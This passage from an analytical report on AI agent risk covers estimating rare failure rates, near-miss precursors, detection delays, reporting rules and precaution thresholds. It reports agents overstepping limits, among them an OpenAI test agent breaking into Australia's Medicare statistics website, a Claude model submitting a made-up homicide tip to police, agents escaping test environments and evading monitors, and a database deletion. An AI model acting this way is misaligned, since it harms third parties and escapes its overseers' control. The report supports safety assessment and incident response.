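θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

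θ is the assessor's prior confidence, ε is the goal and p is the claimed limit. The table shows how many harmless runs would bring confidence in the claim to 95%.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Harmless runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence saves no testing compared with the rule of three, while one who starts with 95% needs no tests because her prior already implies the claim. The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the prior. For a car, that evidence might include an analysis of the design and its backup systems. Nobody can yet inspect a language model's design closely enough to justify 90% confidence in such a low rate.

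The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and the runs are independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing on the same version of the software, so each update of an agent would need new runs or an argument that the old ones still apply. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by allowing the probability of a failure to depend on whether the previous run failed.

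### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A harmless result can still show how close a model came to causing harm. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refused once might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each prompt in a small test, then uses the highest values to predict how high it would be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

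Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share, the line is:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. In this invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The remaining rows follow from the line.

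| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts, with one attempt at each, would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. The developer could still see from the forecast the risk of harmful answers after release, when customers send a million prompts.

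Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But they never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, while a popular model may answer billions of prompts a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does.

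*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

Their analysis divides the forecast's error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores do not follow a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare, risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only ordinary prompts. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would usually include none, while a set of 891 would usually include at least one.

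Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where models had to protect a password, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But an accurate forecast does not guarantee a safe model. When they left out a restriction that discouraged riskier behaviour, training made the forecast more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

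Another approach makes failures common enough to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take two versions of a model, from before and after it was trained to avoid a particular failure. They reverse the effect of that training, and keep pushing in the same direction, until the failure is frequent. From the failures they observe, they calculate how quickly the rate rose and extrapolate back to the original models. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

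This requires full access to both versions of the model, and it fails if the exaggerated model makes different mistakes from the real one. The tests also used short pieces of code that a program could check. Applying either method to agents would require a way to score entire runs, including runs that last many hours. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous, so developers would need better containment than they had in the 2026 incidents.

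### Conformal risk control

A developer can choose which actions an agent may take without approval, instead of estimating how often it causes harm. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples of harmful and harmless actions to set a cut-off for how risky those actions can be. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that operates a mobile phone. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. The phone carries out actions that score up to the cut-off, τ, and riskier ones go to another model, which can stop the agent, have it reconsider or prompt the user to confirm.

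To choose τ, the developer tries cut-offs on n labelled actions and counts the harmful ones that would have gone ahead. If k(τ) is that number and α is the highest acceptable rate, the developer takes the highest cut-off for which:

[k(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,075 labelled actions and a limit of 5%, for example, up to 52 harmful actions may fall below the cut-off. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next action will be harmful. Because of it, the left side equals 1/(n + 1) even if no harmful action falls below the cut-off, so the method cannot guarantee a lower rate. For 1,075 actions, this minimum is about 0.09%. A guarantee of one in a million would require 999,999 labelled actions.

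That is about a third of the number the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over possible sets of labelled actions, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the limit. The rule of three gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

The guarantee also limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions an agent proposes, including those the system blocks. If α is 1% and the system blocks half of all actions, up to 2% of the actions that go ahead could be harmful. As with irreversible actions, a low rate of harm per action can mean a high rate per job.

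Finally, the labelled actions must be exchangeable with future ones, meaning that their order carries no information and they all come from the same conditions. A new app, an updated model or a new kind of attack can break this assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelled actions that resemble current use, but this works only if there are some.

On 150 harmful test tasks, the system carried out harmful actions at a rate of 4.37%, slightly higher than the 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent alone. It still improved the agent's overall performance, responding correctly to 80% of tasks compared with 44%. But a cut-off fitted to observed harm does not necessarily reduce harm, because the method lets the agent take as much risk as the limit allows.

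### Near misses as precursors

Near misses can provide information about accidents that have not yet happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them this way since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Reactor operators must report equipment failures and other unusual events. Analysts then use a risk model of the plant to calculate the probability that each event would lead to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

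In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The lining held, so that year would look like any other in a count of accidents, but analysts estimated that the plant's condition had added about six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

The same calculation could work for agents. Suppose that in a million test runs, agents escape their test environment 50 times without causing serious harm. Investigators estimate that an escaped agent has a 20% chance of finding a poorly protected system, a 30% chance of doing serious damage there, and a 10% chance of evading the monitors for long enough. The estimated rate of serious harm is:

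(50 / 1,000,000) × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 in 10 million runs

The absence of serious harm alone would only let developers conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate was below three in a million. The precursor estimate is a tenth of that, but it depends on three probabilities that someone has to justify. Developers could measure some of them by restarting agents many times from the point of escape, as Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within its attack.

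Nuclear regulators have a risk model for each plant, and the law requires operators to report events. Without similar reporting, many of an AI developer's near misses would go uncounted and the estimated rate would be too low. The risk model may also omit a route to disaster, and could then give even a very serious near miss a low probability of leading to one.

A simpler use of near misses has misled managers in workplace safety. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle and assumed that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his ratio. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele argue that serious accidents often have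 different causes from minor ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. That rate mostly reflected slips and falls rather than the risk of an explosion.

Waymo's data also show that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can change. Its benchmark for human drivers implies about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo had about one for every 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious crashes, when there were actually three. The same method might underestimate serious harm from another system.

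A near miss is most useful when it could have led to the serious harm by a known route. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission setting stops it, the attempt is good evidence about the risk of deletion, while a hundred badly named files probably are not.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Small losses are a particularly poor guide to catastrophes when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. A common model is the power law. If a loss exceeds x₀, the probability that it also exceeds a larger amount x is:

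(x / x₀)<sup>−α</sup>

The exponent α, unrelated to the limit in conformal risk control, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that the number of identities stolen per data breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. The observed average depends mainly on the few largest losses, so it is a very unstable value for h in the expected-harm model.

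The next table assumes that one agent run in 1,000 causes a loss above $1,000.

| Exponent | Runs per loss above $1 million | Runs per loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 130,000 | 16 million |
| 1.0 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1.5 | 32 million | 1 trillion |

All three agents cause small losses equally often, but their rates of billion-dollar losses differ by a factor of more than 60,000. Data on small losses might not be enough to tell which row applies. With 100 recorded losses above $1,000 and a true exponent of 1, a 95% interval for the exponent would be about 0.8 to 1.2. Across that interval, the estimated rate of billion-dollar losses ranges from one in 63 million runs to one in 16 billion. These estimates also assume that the same power law holds from $1,000 to $1 billion, but a billion-dollar loss may require a different kind of failure.

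Ranking agents by the onset of small harms can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose an older agent causes a loss above $1,000 in one run in 1,000, with an exponent of 1.5, and a newer agent does so in one run in 10,000, with an exponent of 0.7. The newer agent causes a tenth as many losses above $1,000 but is about 6,000 times as likely to cause a billion-dollar loss. A regulator who defined onset as one loss above $1,000 per 1,000 runs would restrict the older agent and release the newer one.

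## Harm that is noticed late, and how far below onset to set a threshold

A serious loss may be missing from a company's records because it has not happened yet or because nobody has found it. For example, an agent might copy a password in June that a criminal does not use until December, or the criminal might use it in June without the company finding out until December. Other harm has no clear beginning because it consists of many small effects that only become serious together. All three problems make agents look safer than they are, and the error grows if agents become more capable while investigators wait.

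### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on September 10. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later.

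OpenAI told no one in Australia about the break-in until 83 days after it happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives one day more because it counts from June 18, the date in America, to September 10, the date in Australia. OpenAI noticed the break-in within 54 days, then took at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

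Detection delay is the time until someone able to act discovers the event, so it depends on which action matters. OpenAI could restrict its agents once it knew about the break-in. But the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and only Services Australia could fix that flaw. The detection delay for the repair therefore lasted until Services Australia found out on September 11, the 84th day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted data, but anyone else who found the flaw before it was fixed could have used it.

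Anthropic had a similar delay with a less serious incident. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that on July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a made-up sighting to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the same dates and quotes the police department, which called the delay unacceptable.

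The evidence about Google is weaker. It comes from a TechRadar opinion column by a security company's chief operating officer, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, which says that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The four months run until Google publicly confirmed the breaches, so it may have known about them much earlier.

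| Incident | Until the developer found it | Until it told the affected organisation | Until public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | 83 days | – |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 81 days | – |
| Gemini and three companies | – | – | About four months |

These delays depend partly on when the companies decided to look. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a search of old test runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the delay might have been much longer. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Anything it finds from the start of that period will have gone unnoticed for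 almost a year.

Late notice can also mean that evidence is deleted before the victim knows to save it. According to the TechRadar column, organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. If a developer notified such an organisation 83 days after a break-in, the organisation would have a week to save the relevant logs.

### Correcting for harm that nobody has found yet

Statisticians call an observation censored when they stop watching before they know the outcome. A session that ended last week without known harm is censored, because harm may still occur or be discovered.

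Suppose a company has followed 1,000 agent sessions for 60 days. It found harm from six of them in the first 30 days and from four more in the next 30. It has followed another 1,000 sessions for only 30 days and found harm from six. The company should calculate the risk for each period among the sessions it was still following, which is 12 in 2,000 for the first 30 days and 4 in 994 for the next 30. Together these give a 60-day risk of 1.0%. Dividing all 16 harmful sessions by 2,000 would give only 0.8%, because half of the sessions have not been followed long enough for late harm to be found.

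A company that knows how long it usually takes to find incidents can correct its recent counts in a similar way. In this invented example, the company checks its records on September 30 and divides each month's count by the share of that month's incidents it would normally have found by then.

| Month of the incident | Found by September 30 | Share usually found by then | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
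| June | 19 | 95% | 20 |
| July | 18 | 75% | 24 |
| August | 15 | 50% | 30 |
| September | 8 | 20% | 40 |

The raw counts fall by more than half, but the corrected counts double. The September estimate is very uncertain, since random variation in eight incidents gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 79. It is still a better guide than the raw count, which would suggest that agents were becoming safer.

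The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the usual delay, and recent incidents make that delay look too short. Any incident from the past month already in the records must have taken less than a month to find. Epidemiologists had this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to estimate how long people took to develop AIDS after an infected blood transfusion. They could study only people who had already fallen ill, so a simple average left out the slowest cases. An AI company can reduce the bias by estimating delays from older incidents, but a large search of old transcripts changes the delays for every later month.

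Serious incidents may also take longer to reach the public than minor ones. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models but did not mention the Medicare break-in, which it had known about for at least a month. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect third parties, and the six reports came from faster tracks. An outsider who corrected for the average delay would undercount the incidents that harmed other organisations. Correcting for delay also cannot account for harm that nobody ever finds.

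### The margin for growth during the delay

When an agent's capability or use is growing, the level of risk changes in the months between a warning and the safeguard that follows. Suppose harm begins when agents work on tasks that take 12 hours, and the length of the tasks they work on doubles every 120 days. A company takes 84 days to learn that tasks have reached a given length, and another 90 to design and introduce safeguards. In those 174 days, tasks become about 2.7 times as long. If the company sets its threshold at 12 hours, agents will be working on tasks of almost 33 hours by the time the safeguards take effect.

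To have the safeguards ready at the onset of harm, the company must set its threshold lower:

threshold = onset / 2<sup>D/T</sup>

D is the number of days for detection and response together, and T is the number of days in which the exposure variable doubles. The exponent D/T is the number of doublings during the delay, so the denominator is the factor by which exposure grows. With an onset of 12 hours, D = 174 and T = 120:

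12 / 2<sup>174/120</sup> = 12 / 2.73 = 4.4 hours

The table shows how the threshold changes with the delay and the doubling time, with the onset still at 12 hours.

| Detection and response | Doubling every 60 days | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11.1 hours | 11.5 hours | 11.8 hours |
| 30 days | 8.5 hours | 10.1 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 84 days | 4.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 9.4 hours |
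| 174 days | 1.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 7.3 hours |

A developer that responds faster can therefore justify a higher threshold. If it measured task length every day from its own logs, the only remaining delay would be the 90-day response, and the threshold in the main example would rise from 4.4 to 7.1 hours.

The formula assumes that task length tracks harm, but this assumption fails for some accidents. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database in nine seconds. Such accidents need a different exposure variable, with its own doubling time.

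Steady growth is also an assumption, since developers release models one at a time and task length may jump. If agents are at a threshold of 4.4 hours, one release that doubles task length would bring them to 8.8 hours, and a second such release before the safeguards are ready would bring them to 17.6. A developer that expects two such releases during the delay needs a margin of at least a factor of four.

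Detection delays also vary, and a threshold based on the average delay would leave too little margin for about half of incidents. If a company allowed for a detection delay of 300 days, with the same 90-day response, its threshold would fall to 1.3 hours. A company could reasonably choose a delay that most past incidents did not exceed, though incidents with the longest delays are the least likely to have been recorded yet.

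Growth matters less if the company can impose a hard limit. A company that stops every agent after four hours does not need to plan for run length doubling. But a more capable model can do more in four hours, so the company would need to review the limit with each release. The formula is most useful when exposure keeps growing until somebody responds.

Late discovery can also distort the estimate of the onset. A company might discover its first harmful event when tasks take 12 hours, although the event happened 84 days earlier, when tasks took about 7.4 hours. If the company used the exposure on the day of discovery, it would overestimate the onset by more than 60%. It can avoid this error by recording what the exposure was on the day of the event.

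The margin covers only growth during the delay. The company would still need to allow for differences between test and live systems, much as toxicologists use uncertainty factors.

### A stress test on ten incidents

Harm that accumulates gradually may never produce an event to discover. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules for reporting AI incidents would detect such harm. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. Some events trigger a response immediately, including a developer losing control of a model or someone stealing its weights.

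The researchers then worked through ten incidents, asking which criterion would have triggered a response, when, and on what evidence. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would differ. Applying their rules, they escalated five incidents, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. The escalated incidents included the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code. One alert concerned an exposed database that gave researchers 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, which did little harm but could have done much more.

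Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause rules to miss incidents:

- Some rules require confirmed harm even when the developer can see only the danger. If someone steals a model's weights, the damage may happen on computers that the developer can't monitor.
- Rules often assess each incident separately. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok model produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. One image might count as a moderate harm, while all of them together would count as severe.
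- Some legal thresholds are hard to test, such as whether an AI system has infringed laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Most rules assume a distinct event, although some harms continue at a low level across a large population.

Gomez and colleagues take their example of a continuing harm from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm threshold below that rate would be exceeded constantly, while one above it would miss the problem altogether. They propose monitoring changes in the rate, severity or distribution of such harms, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set the increases that trigger a report.

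Whether this works depends on sample size. If OpenAI checked a random million users each week, it should find about 700 with these risk factors. A rise to 0.08% would add about 100, which is unlikely to be chance. In a sample of 10,000, the expected number would rise from seven to eight, which nobody could distinguish from random variation.

Monitoring changes in the rate cannot show whether the existing rate is acceptable. Half a million affected people a week would never trigger a report if the number stayed constant, so regulators would also need an absolute limit. Some of these people would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so estimating damage onset would require comparing them with similar people who use it less or not at all.

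Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on incidents they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently. Both the fake images and the psychological harm met their rules for escalation, yet neither reached the required severity in any single category when they used numerical definitions. The result therefore depends partly on judgement about how to combine harms. The four patterns are still plausible, because most follow from the wording of the rules.

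### Legal triggers and the October 2026 guidance

Under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, companies mostly have to report only harm that has already happened. Under the October 2026 guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, an agent's uninstructed actions can amount to a control incident even if they harm nobody. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

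| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Not required |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, injury after a loss of control or the theft of model weights, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | Yes, except for deception | Not required |
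| US guidance | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent | No | Voluntary reports |

The Medicare break-in would probably not meet the harm-based triggers in either law, since OpenAI found no sign of injury or major damage, but it easily fits the American definition of a control incident. Both laws start their reporting deadline, generally 15 days, when the company learns of the incident. A company that takes 54 days to notice an incident still has the full 15 days to report it, so the deadline does not shorten the detection delay.

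Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures in finance as a more practical model, with measurable triggers such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours or a cost above €100,000. Those rules also require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause, whereas SB 53 judges each incident alone. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) similarly criticized the EU's draft reporting guidelines for assuming that one system causes one incident. The paper's counterexample is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped almost a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes.

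The American agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that escapes its test environment has caused a control incident even if it harms nobody. If a firewall stops the escape at the last moment, the event is a near miss. Investigators can count both before any damage occurs, so the definitions are useful for estimating an onset early.

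The definition leaves out some dangerous behaviour, such as an agent following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The agencies treat that action as instructed, so they do not consider it primarily a control incident. This makes sense for studying a model's own tendencies, but an estimate of all the harm from deployed agents would need to count such attacks separately.

The ten practices in the guidance are voluntary, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Until companies use the same scores, their totals may mix trivial breaches with serious ones. The National Law Review says the guidance also asks developers to notify organisations whose systems their agents compromised, and to tell government about near misses after making any legally required reports. The guidance also recommends replaying an incident before restarting an agent, to check that the new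 controls would have caught it.

### Estimating onset without victims

The most serious objection to fitting thresholds to observed harm is that somebody has to be harmed first. This may be acceptable for a deleted file, because the company can restore it and adjust the threshold. There may be no chance to adjust after a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into containing the harm, regaining control, repairing technical systems and restoring society. A company might manage the first three after a large attack and still be unable to undo the attack's effects on people.

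In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose acting before harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization already requires countries to report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and Machado apply the same reasoning to stolen model weights, because by the time anyone confirms the damage it may be too late to contain it.

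Supporters of fitted thresholds can reply that an onset does not have to be the onset of the final harm. AISI's simulated supply chain attacks, for example, gave an onset without damaging any live system. Near misses can also give an onset outside the laboratory. If agents begin to attempt escapes at a certain level of autonomy, a developer can use that level as the onset even if every attempt fails.

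This reply works well when people understand how the early event would lead to the final harm and can safely test most of the steps, as with a blocked attempt to delete a database. It is weaker for biological attacks, because a computer simulation leaves out the physical work that stops most attackers. It also fails if the model behaves differently in a simulation, or if the catastrophe has a cause that nobody thought to simulate.

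Developers can use simulated victims in place of many real ones, but the more they do so, the more the threshold depends on a theory of how simulated harm relates to real harm. For irreversible harm, that is a reason to set the threshold further below the simulated onset rather than wait for a real case.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to decide when a forecast of frost justifies protecting crops, gives one way to choose the size of the margin. A precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Without it, the expected loss is the probability of harm, p, multiplied by L. The precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than that, so the rule is to act when:

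p > C / L

If an engineer's supervision costs $50 per run and would prevent a $5,000 loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. In the invented example of an agent with 20 runs at each length, the rising-hazard curve reached 1% at 1.3 hours between checks and the constant-hazard curve at 0.3 hours. The company should therefore supervise runs longer than 1.3 hours if it trusts the first curve, or longer than 0.3 hours if it trusts the second. If supervision prevented only half of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 2%.

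The rule supports a wide margin when the loss is much larger than the cost of the precaution. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, it can be worthwhile even when 98 times out of 100 no harm would have occurred without it. People may see those 98 cases as false alarms, although the decision to act was right each time.

A developer and the public may choose different thresholds because they bear different losses. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the $5,000, it is better off waiting until the probability reaches 10%, which happens at 4.1 hours on the rising-hazard curve. This is a reason for a regulator to set the limit, or for laws that make the developer pay for harm to others.

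The rule gives less guidance for catastrophes. If L includes the deaths of millions of people, the rule justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. The same happens when the loss is heavy-tailed and its theoretical average is infinite. Someone must still decide which improbable dangers to take seriously, and whether the precaution creates dangers of its own, for example by delaying a tool that defenders need.

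Investigating false alarms can be expensive, especially when harm is rare. Suppose ten of a million agent runs are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff will receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If each alert takes $100 to investigate, the company spends about $11,000 for every harmful run it finds. That is worth spending to stop a run that would have destroyed a customer's database, but not one that would have misnamed a file.

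Too many alerts can also make people slower to respond to the real ones. Services Australia checked its public mailbox only once a day, and the minister responsible said the mailbox was prone to hoaxes. OpenAI's email sat there for about 36 hours. But OpenAI had spent at least 29 days confirming the facts before it wrote, and a mistaken warning in August would have taken up little more than some of the agency's staff time. Under the cost-loss rule, OpenAI should have sent a provisional warning as soon as it had good evidence of a flaw in a government server. Kwon accepted at the October hearing that it was better to inform people even with partial information.
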